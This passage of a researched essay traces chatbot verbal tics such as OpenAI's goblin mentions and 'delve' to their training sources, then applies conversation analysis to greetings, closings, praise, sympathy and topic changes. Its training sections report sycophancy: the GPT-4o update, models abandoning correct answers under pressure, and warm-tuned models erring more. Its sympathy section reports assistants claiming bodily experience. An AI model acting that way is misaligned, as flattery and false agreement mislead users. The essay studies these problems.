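In the most informative step, OpenAI combined two of the comparisons in the table by tracking mentions over the course of training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if they had quadrupled from 1% to 4% of replies with the prompt, they might have gone from 0.01% to nearly 0.04% without it. The prompt made creatures more common at any given point in training, but training also made them more common without the prompt, even though the Nerdy reward applied only when the prompt was present. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

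That is a reasonable conclusion, though OpenAI doesn't report retraining the same model without the Nerdy reward, which would have ruled out other causes. The reward also explains the increase in goblin mentions better than their origin. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that by April 2026 some users had been noticing the creatures for at least a year, which is well before GPT-5.1. OpenAI accepts that the habit may have started earlier.

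A habit can also persist without the reward that spread it. Developers reuse some of the replies that a model writes during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If those replies mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them too, even without a reward, and its replies add more goblin examples to later training data. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

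OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words. Mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, so the Nerdy prompt can't have caused the habit in that model. Anyone who examined only GPT-5.5's rewards might have overlooked the example replies.

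OpenAI resorted to an instruction for Codex. Gizmodo reports that the instruction, which appeared twice in the prompt, was never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI gives no figures for how well it worked.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a harder task a year earlier, when it tried to explain why its April 2025 update had made GPT-4o so sycophantic. Sycophancy is harder to search for than mentions of goblins because it has no single word to count. The cause was also harder to isolate, since one reward signal clearly favoured goblins, while the GPT-4o update combined several changes, including the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

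The ratings may have contributed to the problem in training and then helped hide it in testing. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on measures that included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The users seemed to like it. A model that has learned to please raters will tend to do well when people rate it, so this test was poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI also had no deployment test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were good.

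OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. To establish how much user ratings contributed to the sycophancy, OpenAI would have had to train versions of the update, leaving out one change at a time. Its fuller account doesn't report any such tests.

### Overused words and human feedback

Academic work on overused words began with scientific English. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched biomedical abstracts for words that became much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. They kept the 21 words that GPT-3.5 also used more often than people did when writing abstracts. "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

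They then looked for the cause. The words were far less common in Wikipedia, news text and human-written abstracts than in GPT-3.5's abstracts, which is evidence against human text as the main source. None of the national varieties of English they checked used the words unusually often either, which weakened a popular theory that "delve" came from Nigerian English or other dialects spoken by the workers who rated replies.

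Juzek and Ward also compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2. GPT-3.5's abstracts were slightly harder for the base version to predict than human ones, but considerably easier for the chat version. The later training had therefore moved the model towards this kind of prose. But the chat version had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and the test measured the prose as a whole, so it couldn't separate the effects of the two stages or isolate particular words. In an experiment, 201 participants in India showed no significant overall preference for abstracts with the 21 words. They preferred the alternative when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

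In a larger follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the tuned model's. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human writers did.

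To find out whether raters could have caused this, the researchers recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, and showed them pairs of abstracts of similar length. In each pair, one abstract contained many of the words that the tuned model favoured and the other contained few. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 4,039 judgements remained. Of these, 52.4% favoured the abstract with more of the words, a statistically significant difference from an even split (chi-square test).

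The evidence is weaker than that test suggests, because the test treats every judgement as independent even though each person could contribute up to 20. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. They report a highly significant result, but it compares the preference with zero when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The model's figures imply a 95% interval of about 49% to 55%, which includes an even split.

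Even if the preference is real, it is small. By the amplification formula, a 52.4% preference multiplies the odds by about 2.6 at β = 0.1. The more than eightyfold increase for "nuanced" would need a β of about 0.02. Participants also chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", so their preferences can't explain the increase in that word.

The study also does not isolate preference training, because the tuned Llama had undergone supervised fine-tuning too. Juzek and Ward acknowledge this, but argue that instruction tuning was not known to cause overuse of words. That was a fair reading in 2025, but researchers have since tested checkpoints from between the two stages, and fine-tuning now looks much more important.

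### What open models reveal about each stage

Some developers release a model's checkpoints from more than one stage of training. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, used such models to study a Mandarin construction meaning "not X, but Y", which Chinese readers often regard as a sign of AI writing. In all five model families, the construction was more common after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model. Its frequency rose again after DPO in both families with a DPO checkpoint. In the public preference data for those two families, the preferred answers were 14.7% more likely than the rejected ones to contain the construction in one dataset, and 26.5% more likely in the other.

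One would expect this pattern if example replies and preference training both contributed, but as Peng and colleagues say, it is only a correlation. The rises also did not produce a conspicuous habit. Ten of the twelve open checkpoints used the construction less often than the human writers in the study, while five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as those writers. Whatever made the commercial models use it so often may be missing from the open ones.

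Example replies could also explain why models from different companies share phrases. *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, a 2025 study of machine-written English and Czech, reports that "testament to" occurred 222 times per million words in its English AI texts, compared with 7 in a human reference corpus. The phrase was rare or absent in base models but appeared in tuned models from several companies. The study suggests that developers passed it on by fine-tuning their models on text from other models. This would be the same loop that OpenAI described, but between companies.

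Later training doesn't always add habits. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared about 8,000 words from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with about 9,000 from the tuned version. The base model used four em dashes and the tuned model none. Four dashes is very little evidence, but the tuned model also used less formatting.

The closest measurements to stock pleasantries come from Yang and colleagues, who followed OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 through training. One of their tests measures what they call social sycophancy. It combines how often a reply to a request for advice offers emotional validation, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem. These are the average scores as percentages:

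| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Nearly all of the increase occurred during fine-tuning, when emotional validation rose sharply in every model family. Across this and two other tests, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning also used more examples than preference training, from 7 times as many for Tülu 3 to 43 times as many for SmolLM3. The datasets that most strongly activated the models' internal direction for sycophancy were all fine-tuning datasets, and they tended to contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun".

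Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. However, other companies' models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had been through preference training themselves. They could have acquired a preference for validation there, which OLMo 3 then learned by imitating their text. Checkpoints can show when a model acquired a habit, but not where the models that wrote its training data got it.

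An experiment on the same OLMo 3 model suggests the opposite. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked it multiple-choice questions and then told it that its correct answer was wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. In Yang and colleagues' test, which measured how often the model gave up correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, DPO raised the rate only from 60.5% to 63.8%. The stage that appears responsible can therefore depend on the test.

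Besides comparing checkpoints, Blank and colleagues changed the training. In about half of OLMo 3's preference data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred reply and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected reply. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to pressure. When the researchers trained OLMo 3 on this part of the data alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the preferred and rejected labels, it gave in 0.6% of the time. This is strong evidence that preference training caused the change.

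Yet the data contained no example of a model giving in. Only 4% of it was conversations with more than one turn, and in the handful where a user corrected a fact, both replies did what the user asked. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal was spread thinly across replies that looked harmless. They tried to filter it out but found that this would mean discarding much of the dataset. If pleasantries can spread in the same way, the preference data could still be their source even if a search for "great question" finds nothing.

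The most convincing test for a pleasantry would also involve retraining. Peng and colleagues outline such a test for the construction they study. The researcher starts several runs from the same fine-tuned model, with the same prompts, data sources and amount of training, and edits only the preference pairs that contain the expression. Repeating this with different random seeds shows whether the difference exceeds ordinary variation between runs. A developer could test openers the same way at the fine-tuning stage by cutting the first sentence from example replies that begin with praise.

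### Removing a phrase

A developer can also suppress a phrase without knowing where it came from. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) first compared models' creative writing with human writing to find what each model overused. The name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as common in Gemma 3 12B's stories as in human text.

Their sampler then watches the text as the model writes. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token. When a listed phrase appears, the sampler goes back to the token that began it, lowers that token's probability and chooses again. The strength of the ban, *s*, runs from 0 to 1:

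$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

At *s* = 0.2 the sampler divides the probability by 100. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving and "tapestry" is on the list. The word's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.0099, but the next candidate, "mural", has only 0.0005, so the model still writes "tapestry". A weaker ban therefore lets the model use a listed word when there is no good alternative.

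The sampler removed every listed phrase in the main test, with no loss of quality according to a language-model judge, but it made generation 69% slower with 1,000 phrases and 96% slower with 8,000. A list of pleasantries would be much shorter and should slow generation less. Paech and colleagues also trained the suppression into the model using Final Token Preference Optimization, which adjusts only the choice at the point where the phrase would begin and keeps other probabilities close to their original values. On Gemma it removed 83–92% of the listed patterns and left writing quality almost unchanged. Ordinary DPO removed 80–82% and reduced the quality score from 67.8 to between 54.6 and 63.0. The new method removed only 66% on Llama 3.3 70B.

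All of this concerned creative writing, where replacing "Elara" with "Nadia" solves the problem. An assistant that replaces "What a great question!" with "Excellent question!" still opens with a compliment. The sampler chooses only from tokens to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability, so if most of those begin a compliment, the result will probably be another compliment. Paech and colleagues cite earlier work in which models replaced banned words with closely related ones. Training on alternatives might work better if they included the first word of the actual answer, such as "Lower" in the reply about the egg. The same would apply to a closing offer, where the best alternative is usually to end the reply.

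### From goblins to compliments

Some of OpenAI's findings about the goblins should also apply to pleasantries. A reward for a cheerful personality could make the assistant more effusive for users who never chose that personality. Training on the model's earlier replies could preserve a compliment even after the developer has corrected the reward. It would therefore make sense to check whether an opener is more common in particular settings, then measure how often it appears at each stage of training, with and without the prompts for those settings.

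But mentions of goblins are unusually easy to trace. People rarely mention goblins when they explain software, so even a small increase is suspicious. Compliments and offers of help are common in human conversation and customer service, so a base model has plenty of chances to learn them. They also come in many wordings, so a search for one phrase will miss most of them. And an opener that already appears in 40% of replies cannot become 175% more common, so a developer who looks only for increases that large will miss it.

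Filtering is also harder to apply to pleasantries. Removing every example with a goblin loses almost no data, but removing every friendly reply could lose a large share of it, as happened with bold type and lists. Editing the replies would keep their content and let the developer leave in the pleasantries that suit their context. Peng and colleagues judged that the context called for 45.9% of the "not X, but Y" constructions they classified in commercial models' answers, and a blanket ban would have removed those too.

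Nobody at OpenAI had asked for goblins, but a developer may well have asked for warmth in the system prompt, in the guidance for people who write example replies and in the reward. If each source adds a little to the habit, removing one may make no visible difference, and the developer could wrongly conclude that it had no effect. It is therefore safer to test the sources of a pleasantry in combination as well as one at a time.

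## What pleasantries do in human conversation

A developer needs to know more than a pleasantry's origin and wording to decide which uses of it to keep. A neighbour who asks "How are you?" over the fence expects "Fine, thanks", while a doctor who asks it may want a list of symptoms. Schegloff and Sacks argued that people in conversation constantly ask of a remark "why that now", and that a remark's place in the conversation can determine what kind of remark it is. For example, the words "six minutes" are an answer only because they follow a question.

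### Greetings and "How are you?"

The phonetician John Laver developed Malinowski's idea of phatic talk in a 1975 essay, *Communicative Functions of Phatic Communion*. He pointed out that such talk comes mostly at the start and end of an encounter. At the start, it fills the silence and lets people find out how they stand with each other before they commit to a subject. At the end, it softens the parting and confirms that the relationship will continue. Laver also thought that rank affected what people could make small talk about. Anyone can mention the weather, and a manager can tell a new employee "You look busy", but the employee would be safer commenting on his own day than on the manager's.

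Greetings also confirm that someone is there. In a 1968 study of about 500 telephone calls, Schegloff found that the person who picked up spoke first in all but one. He treated the ring as a summons and "hello" as the answer. In the exception, the person who picked up was silent, and after a second the caller said "hello", in effect repeating the summons. A missing greeting therefore leaves the caller unsure whether anyone is there. "Hello?" in the middle of a call suggests that the line has gone dead. An assistant that greets the user again in its tenth reply may likewise seem to have lost track of the conversation.

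In *How are you?* (1992), Coupland, Coupland and Robinson argued that speakers negotiate how phatic the question "How are you?" is. Talk is phatic to the extent that the speakers' concern for their relationship outweighs their commitment to facts and practical business. Many linguists had treated the question as an empty formula. The researchers studied elderly people's answers to a scripted "How are you?" at the start of interviews about health. In that setting, a person can reasonably reply "fine" or describe a bad hip, and the interviewer's next turn helps to settle which kind of answer was wanted. *Frame negotiation in doctor-elderly patient consultations* (Coupland, Robinson and Coupland, 1994) examines the same tension between sociability and medical business.

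Friends who skip "How are you?" may seem cold or hurried. Asking it twice in one call suggests that the speaker ignored the first answer, and asking it cheerfully after someone has mentioned a funeral is worse. People also use pleasantries to postpone a topic. Schegloff and Sacks noted that the first real topic tends to count as the reason for the call, so a caller who doesn't want her news to seem like the reason can answer "What's new?" with "Not much" and bring it up later. When a user opens with a question about an egg, the reason for the conversation is already clear, and "How are you?" would only delay the answer.

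### "Mm hm", "oh" and "okay"

Listeners contribute a good deal through short words that don't take over the conversation. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025) summarise research on three of them. "Uh-huh", like "mm hm", shows that the listener is following. "Oh" marks a change in what the speaker knows or thinks. "Okay" marks a move from one part of the conversation to the next, such as from the greetings to the topic.

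Listeners use short responses such as "mm hm" to show that they are following. Someone telling a long story by phone who hears none will soon ask whether the other person is still there, but too many at regular intervals make the listener sound distracted. The response also has to fit what came before it. "Mm hm" doesn't answer "How long do I boil it?", and saying "oh" to something the listener already knew falsely presents it as news. Schegloff and Sacks observed that "okay" can close almost any topic, but that people who use it too early may seem brusque or appear to be avoiding the issue.

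A text assistant rarely needs "mm hm", because the user finishes the message before the assistant replies. A voice assistant might need it while someone dictates a long list. Starting every written reply with "Got it!" is less useful, because a relevant answer shows understanding better. The phrase helps more when nothing else would show that the message had arrived, as after "I'm adding the eggs now, wait a moment."

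### Why a closing offer can reopen a conversation

The ordinary rules of turn-taking never bring a conversation to an end, because each finished turn gives somebody the chance to speak next. A person who just stops talking will seem silent, and perhaps angry, rather than finished. Schegloff and Sacks showed that an exchange of goodbyes solves part of this problem. The first speaker says goodbye to propose stopping now, and the second says it back to show that they understand and agree. Someone who says goodbye and leaves no room for a reply is doing something different, such as expressing anger.

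But the other person may still have something to bring up, so before the goodbyes one speaker often says just "O.K." or "We-ell", with falling intonation, at the end of a topic. Schegloff and Sacks call this a possible pre-closing. The speaker passes up the chance to say more and lets the other person raise something new. If the other person also answers "O.K.", both have agreed to close. Otherwise, the conversation can continue for a long time. In one conversation with an 85-page transcript, the first possible pre-closing came on page 20.

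Suppose the man with the egg now says "Great, that's all I needed, thanks." He has had his chance to raise something else and has not taken it. A closing offer gives him that chance again. After "O.K.", the conversation ends unless somebody objects, but if he treats the assistant's stock offer as a real one, he has to turn it down before he can leave. "Would you like a recipe for hollandaise?" is more likely to restart the conversation, because it also supplies a topic. If he says "no, thanks", most assistants will reply again, and that reply may contain another offer.

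People have better ways to end a conversation. Schegloff and Sacks found that callers often appeal to the other person's interests, for example by saying they don't want to tie up the line. Callers also reuse details from earlier in the call. One woman mentioned the television programme *Daktari* near the start, and the caller later closed by letting her get back to it. "Enjoy your egg" works in much the same way. It fits only the conversation it ends, and it requires no answer.

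Making a closing offer in every reply causes a different problem, because most replies don't end the conversation. A user halfway through a recipe gets a phrase that people use when saying goodbye. The offer may also follow a bad answer. Schegloff and Sacks note that when the person who was called tries to close the conversation and the caller won't go along, the caller may be dissatisfied with how the topic was resolved. An assistant that makes the offer regardless gives no sign that it has considered whether the user is dissatisfied.

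Helpline staff have a good reason to ask "Is there anything else?", because they are about to hang up and the caller may have queued for half an hour. A chat assistant lacks that reason because its window stays open. Schegloff and Sacks noted that people who share an office or a car can talk, fall silent and talk again without greetings or goodbyes each time, and a voice assistant in a kitchen is in a similar position. A specific offer can still be worthwhile if the user may not know what the assistant can do. For example, someone who has just learned that he can appeal against a parking fine might be glad to hear that the assistant can draft the letter.

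### Models' imitations of telephone calls

Mayor and colleagues tested whether language models could reproduce these practices. They took 200 conversations from Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls in which American strangers discussed an assigned topic, and had models write matching conversations. GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 each produced two sets of 200 with different instructions, and two smaller models, Vicuna and Wayfarer, produced one set each. Because few of the human transcripts included the beginning of the call, the researchers used a separate sample of 52 to study openings.

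| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Words per turn in the main part | 14.0 | 16.7 to 83.6 |
| Words per turn in the closing | 5.5 | 8.6 to 55.6 |
| "Uh-huh" per 100 words | 1.03 | 0 to about 0.14 |
| Openings with "How are you?" | Under 30% | Almost 100% |
| Closings with "okay" | 83% | Almost none |

In five of the six sets, the instructions asked for greetings and small talk, which partly explains the high rate of "How are you?" But the models tended to use a given courtesy in every opening or in hardly any, whereas people varied. The models also took some courtesies literally. When human strangers said they should talk again, it was usually just a friendly way to end the conversation, but many of the simulated strangers went on to make an appointment.

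Instructions meant to make the conversation sound natural also led to repetition. In one of the Claude sets, the model was told to use "okay", "oh" and "uh-huh", and it began 77% of all turns with "oh". Models often followed "uh-huh" with a full turn, although people use the word to let the other person continue. GPT-4 was repetitive even with only the basic instructions. It began 24% of its turns with "absolutely" and used "I couldn't agree more" in another 7.5%.

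In a second study, people judged whether transcripts came from humans or models, and the models' conversations did not consistently pass as human. These models are now old, and they were imitating strangers on the telephone rather than assisting someone, so the figures are no guide to current assistants. They do show why a developer should be careful with an instruction like "use natural conversational markers", since the model may learn which words to use without learning when to use them.

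### Praise before an answer

When something comes before the answer to a question, the person who asked has reason to wonder why. Conversation analysts have found that people usually accept an invitation promptly but delay a refusal, often with an appreciative phrase such as "That's really kind of you, but…" "Good question" can be a similar sign that the speaker has no ready answer. A person who hears "What a great question!" from an assistant might therefore expect difficulty, even after asking something as simple as how long to boil an egg.

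Praise for a question can be left out without causing a problem, because the question calls for an answer. The praise also raises Laver's issue of rank. Teachers and people chairing a meeting can grade questions, but a pupil who told the teacher "great question" would sound cheeky. An assistant may not have the standing to do it either.

When someone shows an assistant a poem and asks for its opinion, though, the reply should assess the poem, and leaving out what is good about it would be a real omission. Zhao (2026), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, studied how models handle such requests. In the first experiment, each scenario gave the true quality of a performance or creative work, from zero to three hearts. Three versions also gave the speaker's goal, which was to be informative, to make the person feel good, or both, and a fourth gave no goal. The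 models completed the feedback with "was" or "wasn't" and one of "terrible", "bad", "good" and "amazing". People who want to be both kind and truthful about bad work often choose "wasn't terrible".

Zhao compared the models' choices with those of people in an earlier experiment, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.41 and the small Llama 3.1 8B 0.11. When the scenario gave no goal, GPT-4o chose almost exactly as it did when told to be informative, with a correlation of 0.99, so this model at least didn't flatter by default when it had only eight possible replies.

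In a second experiment, people and models wrote their own responses. Human raters preferred the models' responses, but linguistic analysis showed that the models relied too heavily on negative politeness, even in positive situations. Negative politeness, such as hedging and indirectness, avoids imposing on the listener, while positive politeness includes compliments and expressions of interest. Zhao points out that the person receiving the feedback may not be able to tell whether a hedge reflects a real reservation or just the model's habit.

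### Sympathy after a disclosure

Suppose a user writes: "My father died last week. How do I cancel his phone contract?" The next turn is the natural place to acknowledge the death, and instructions alone would seem callous. "I'm sorry about your father", followed by the instructions, is probably enough. If the user then asks where to find the account number, repeating the condolence would delay the answer and start to sound scripted.

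*That Breaks My Heart* (Oliver, 2026) examines what assistants write in such cases. In October 2025, Oliver held twelve conversations each with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude, sending all four the same messages. When Oliver reported a tongue slightly burnt by coffee, Claude replied "Ugh, that's the worst!", described the sensation, suggested yogurt or ice cream, and sympathised about having to wait for the next cup. Every chatbot used both "Oh no" and "Ugh" in replying to a longer story about a paper cut that ended with blood on an important document. Copilot replied "That breaks my heart" to the news that a wild parakeet that used to visit the family's balcony had disappeared.

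A friend who says "I know how that feels" about someone's minor injury is claiming to have had a similar one. Gemini once gave Oliver that reply, although it has no body. "That sounds painful" would have acknowledged the injury without the false claim.

Oliver designed the conversations to elicit empathy, so they can't show how often assistants offer it unprompted. They are also a poor sample of ordinary use. Oliver cites estimates that about 11% of ChatGPT use involves expressing views or feelings without seeking information or action, and that about 3% of Claude use is for emotional or personal purposes such as counselling and companionship. An assistant that offered sympathy by default would therefore usually offer it to someone who had mentioned no trouble.

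The best evidence on how often assistants show human-like behaviours comes from Kim, Bowler and Gatys's *Examining Human-Like Behaviors in LLMs*. In 2026, they generated 21,000 five-turn conversations between assistants and users played by another model. The assistants were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simulated users had seven goals, from chit-chat and personal advice to romance, and five profiles, including one who was socially isolated and one with low self-esteem. A panel of three language models checked each reply for 14 human-like behaviours. Empathy was the most common in all four assistants, and it more than doubled with emotionally vulnerable users, so the assistants were responding to the user and not only repeating a formula. All seven goals were social, so the rates don't apply to other kinds of conversation.

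People then rated 1,077 of the replies, with three raters for each. Replies with empathy or agreement, such as "I'm sorry", scored higher on helpfulness and on their likely effect on the user. Replies scored lower on both when the assistant claimed feelings, a body or personal experience, or expressed a relationship with the user, as in "I've missed you". The raters also considered these claims less appropriate from a model than from a person. All the raters worked for one American technology company, so other users may judge such replies differently.

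Kim and colleagues also tried to control these behaviours in GPT-4.1 mini with a system prompt. They wrote a prompt to reduce the model's claims of selfhood while preserving its empathy. It reduced the claims but raised empathy by 8 percentage points. A prompt that they refined automatically against measured results kept empathy close to its original level.

Sympathy can also imply a promise. In *Who Cares?*, Branch and Covaci wrote instructions for a warm and a neutral version of the same assistant and compared their replies to three users. One user hadn't slept for days and thought others would be better off without them. The warm version replied, "I can stay with you in this conversation." Branch and Covaci think this might encourage the person to keep seeking help, but might also lead them to expect company that the system can't provide later. They recommend a brief acknowledgement followed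 by clear steps towards human support.

Another user asked about a rejected application. "I'm sorry you're dealing with that" is ordinary sympathy from a friend, but if the chatbot of the office that rejected the application says it, the chatbot takes the user's side against a decision it represents. Branch and Covaci prefer the neutral style there, as long as it isn't dismissive. They didn't test how users would react, but their comparison shows that a developer needs to know whose assistant will use a sympathetic sentence before approving it.

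### The benefits and costs of warmth

The case for warmth is strongest when people need help with something painful or embarrassing. Branch and Covaci cite research in which empathic cues improved people's attitudes towards a chatbot and their willingness to engage, especially on sensitive health topics. Oliver cites a well-known study in which health professionals compared ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to nearly 200 patients' questions. They preferred ChatGPT's answers 78.6% of the time and rated them significantly more empathetic. These benefits are practical, because patients who feel dismissed may stop reading and miss good advice.

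Those studies don't show that people want a stock phrase in each reply. The health professionals judged whole answers, and Cheng and colleagues found no significant benefit from a friendly tone by itself. Rapport may also depend on who the user is. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, participants chatted with two versions of GPT-4 with different personalities, anxious or calm in one experiment and extroverted or introverted in another. Every version was instructed to write like someone chatting with a friend, yet affiliation depended on whether the participant and the persona shared traits. Warmth can also have drawbacks. Branch and Covaci describe research on a vaccination chatbot whose supportive phrasing made people feel less in control when the chatbot failed to answer their questions more often.

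The most serious evidence against warmth concerns accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewrites, then asked the original and warm versions questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. They report that the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher. On plain questions the average increase was 7.43 points, which is still large because the original models were wrong only 4% to 35% of the time.

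The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. To check whether any retraining would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. Asking for warmth in a system prompt also tended to increase errors, though less consistently than training for warmth did.

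The experiment didn't test brief courtesies, so it doesn't show that an assistant should never say "hello" or "you're welcome". *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the rewriting instructions. GPT-4o was to write in the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend", validate feelings, reassure, and use "we" to create closeness. It was not to add a greeting unless the user had given one, and it was to limit fillers such as "oh" and "alright". The warm replies therefore contained few added greetings and much emotional support, which is nearly the opposite of a brief courtesy followed by a plain answer.

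The difference matters because people who want to preserve a relationship sometimes soften the truth or avoid contradicting each other. Ibrahim and colleagues propose that a model trained to write like a close friend may pick up this reluctance along with the friendly language. Saying "You're welcome" after a correct answer doesn't create the same pressure to soften the truth. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise and agreement have largely separate directions inside a model, which also suggests that a developer could keep some courtesies without encouraging agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warmer would have the same effect, and they suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.

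The experiment also doesn't show that stock pleasantries are harmless, because the warm models produced some. One model, asked whether vegetarian foods commonly contain hidden meat, began by saying it was glad the user had reached out with the question. Another, asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, apologised for an earlier mix-up and thanked the user for pointing it out, although there had been no earlier turn. It then named John Swinney, when the answer was Alex Salmond. The apology and the error appearing together doesn't show that one caused the other. A researcher could test this by training the same model on two sets of replies that differed only in a short courtesy and comparing the error rates, including on questions from users who are sad or mistaken.

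## How people change topic and how assistants drift

A change of subject can replace an answer, whereas a pleasantry only delays it by a sentence. An assistant can't avoid this problem by sticking to one subject, because a conversation has to progress. In *On the local sensitivity of conversation* (1990), Bergmann explained that speakers face two conflicting demands. Each turn should add something new, which he calls topic progression, and stay connected to what people are already discussing, which he calls topic maintenance.

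In the earlier example of the man who asks how long to boil an egg, the reply "Six minutes" is connected to his question and adds information. "You'd like to boil an egg" is connected but adds nothing, and "The last train leaves at ten" adds information unrelated to his question.

A reply can meet both demands and still drift. The fact that Roman dinners began with eggs is new to the man and connected to his question, but it doesn't help him. Bergmann also argues that people produce topics jointly. One speaker can propose a change, and the other can develop, block or ignore it. Whether a move is drift therefore depends partly on how the user responds.

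### Ways of moving on and coming back

Sacks thought the best way to change topic was to do it gradually, by linking each new remark to the one before. Conversation analysts call this stepwise transition. Yang (2019), in *The Management of Topics in Ordinary Conversation*, gives an example from a telephone call between Lesley and her mother. The mother reports a hailstorm and sums it up as terrible weather for the time of year. Lesley says the flowers aren't coming out, and they compare daffodils, crocuses and snowdrops. Lesley then mentions that she has run out of manure for her roses, but that Mark is coming home the next day and can mix some more. Before long they are agreeing how awful it is to get up in the middle of the night to travel, though neither has announced a new topic.

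Gail Jefferson described this pattern in a 1984 chapter, *On stepwise transition from talk about a trouble to inappropriately next-positioned matters*. In her cases, a speaker describing a trouble sums it up and moves to a side matter. The listener develops the side matter, then says something that fits it but could also lead elsewhere, and a new topic follows. In Lesley's call, the remark about Mark connects the topics in this way, since it belongs to the talk about roses and also introduces his journey. Jefferson studied only talk about troubles. Yang found the same five steps in calls about ordinary subjects, though in only a handful of examples.

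Yang also examined how speakers link each step to the last. They repeat a word, replace it with "it" or "they", or leave out what the other person has just said, as when Lesley answers a remark about daffodils with "Oh I haven't". They also name another member of the same class, such as crocuses after daffodils. An assistant can link boiled eggs to Roman eggs in the same way. But Lesley and her mother each had a chance to return to the earlier topic at every step, while an assistant can take all the steps in one reply.

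A single word can also change the topic much more quickly. In another of Yang's calls, Vera is explaining why a friend didn't want to go out when Jenny happens to mention someone called Jano. Vera says "Oh I met Jano" and reports that Jano is applying for a job. Yang calls this a touched-off transition. The new topic comes straight after the word that prompted it, and the speaker usually marks the jump with "oh", "hey" or "you know".

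In a bounded transition, people close one topic and then start another, which may be unrelated. For example, Lesley promises her mother a cushion cover, they exchange "right" and "yes", and after more than a second of silence her mother asks, "Are you teaching this week?" Button and Casey, whose work Yang summarises, identified three ways to start the new topic. A speaker can invite any news ("What's new?"), ask about something particular in the other person's life, or announce some news of their own. Each lets the other person show no interest before the topic gets going.

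Speakers who leave a topic before it has closed often say so. Schegloff and Sacks called phrases such as "by the way" misplacement markers. Bergmann points out that a speaker who uses one shows respect for the current topic while leaving it. In one of the calls Yang studied, Kevin is discussing family plans with Lesley when he says "one thing by the way" and tells her that he and his wife thought of her when they went out to lunch. Yang found the phrase fairly rare in these calls. An assistant could easily turn it into another verbal tic by using it before every stray fact.

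People also return to earlier topics. Yang found that speakers do this after a lull or when the other person has begun to lead the talk elsewhere, and that they reuse words from the earlier topic. In one of Yang's examples, Carrie, whose husband has died, tells Skip that she has had a very nice letter from Philip Hammond. About four minutes later, when another topic has run out, she says "anyway" and tells him again that she has heard from friends in Norfolk. Skip says what a gentleman Philip is, and later remarks on how far he would have had to travel to the funeral. Carrie responds to both remarks and then goes back to the letter. The other person may not want to return to the topic. Skip had been answering Carrie with little more than "yes", which Yang takes as a sign that he was ready to move on.

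### Coherence from the action under way

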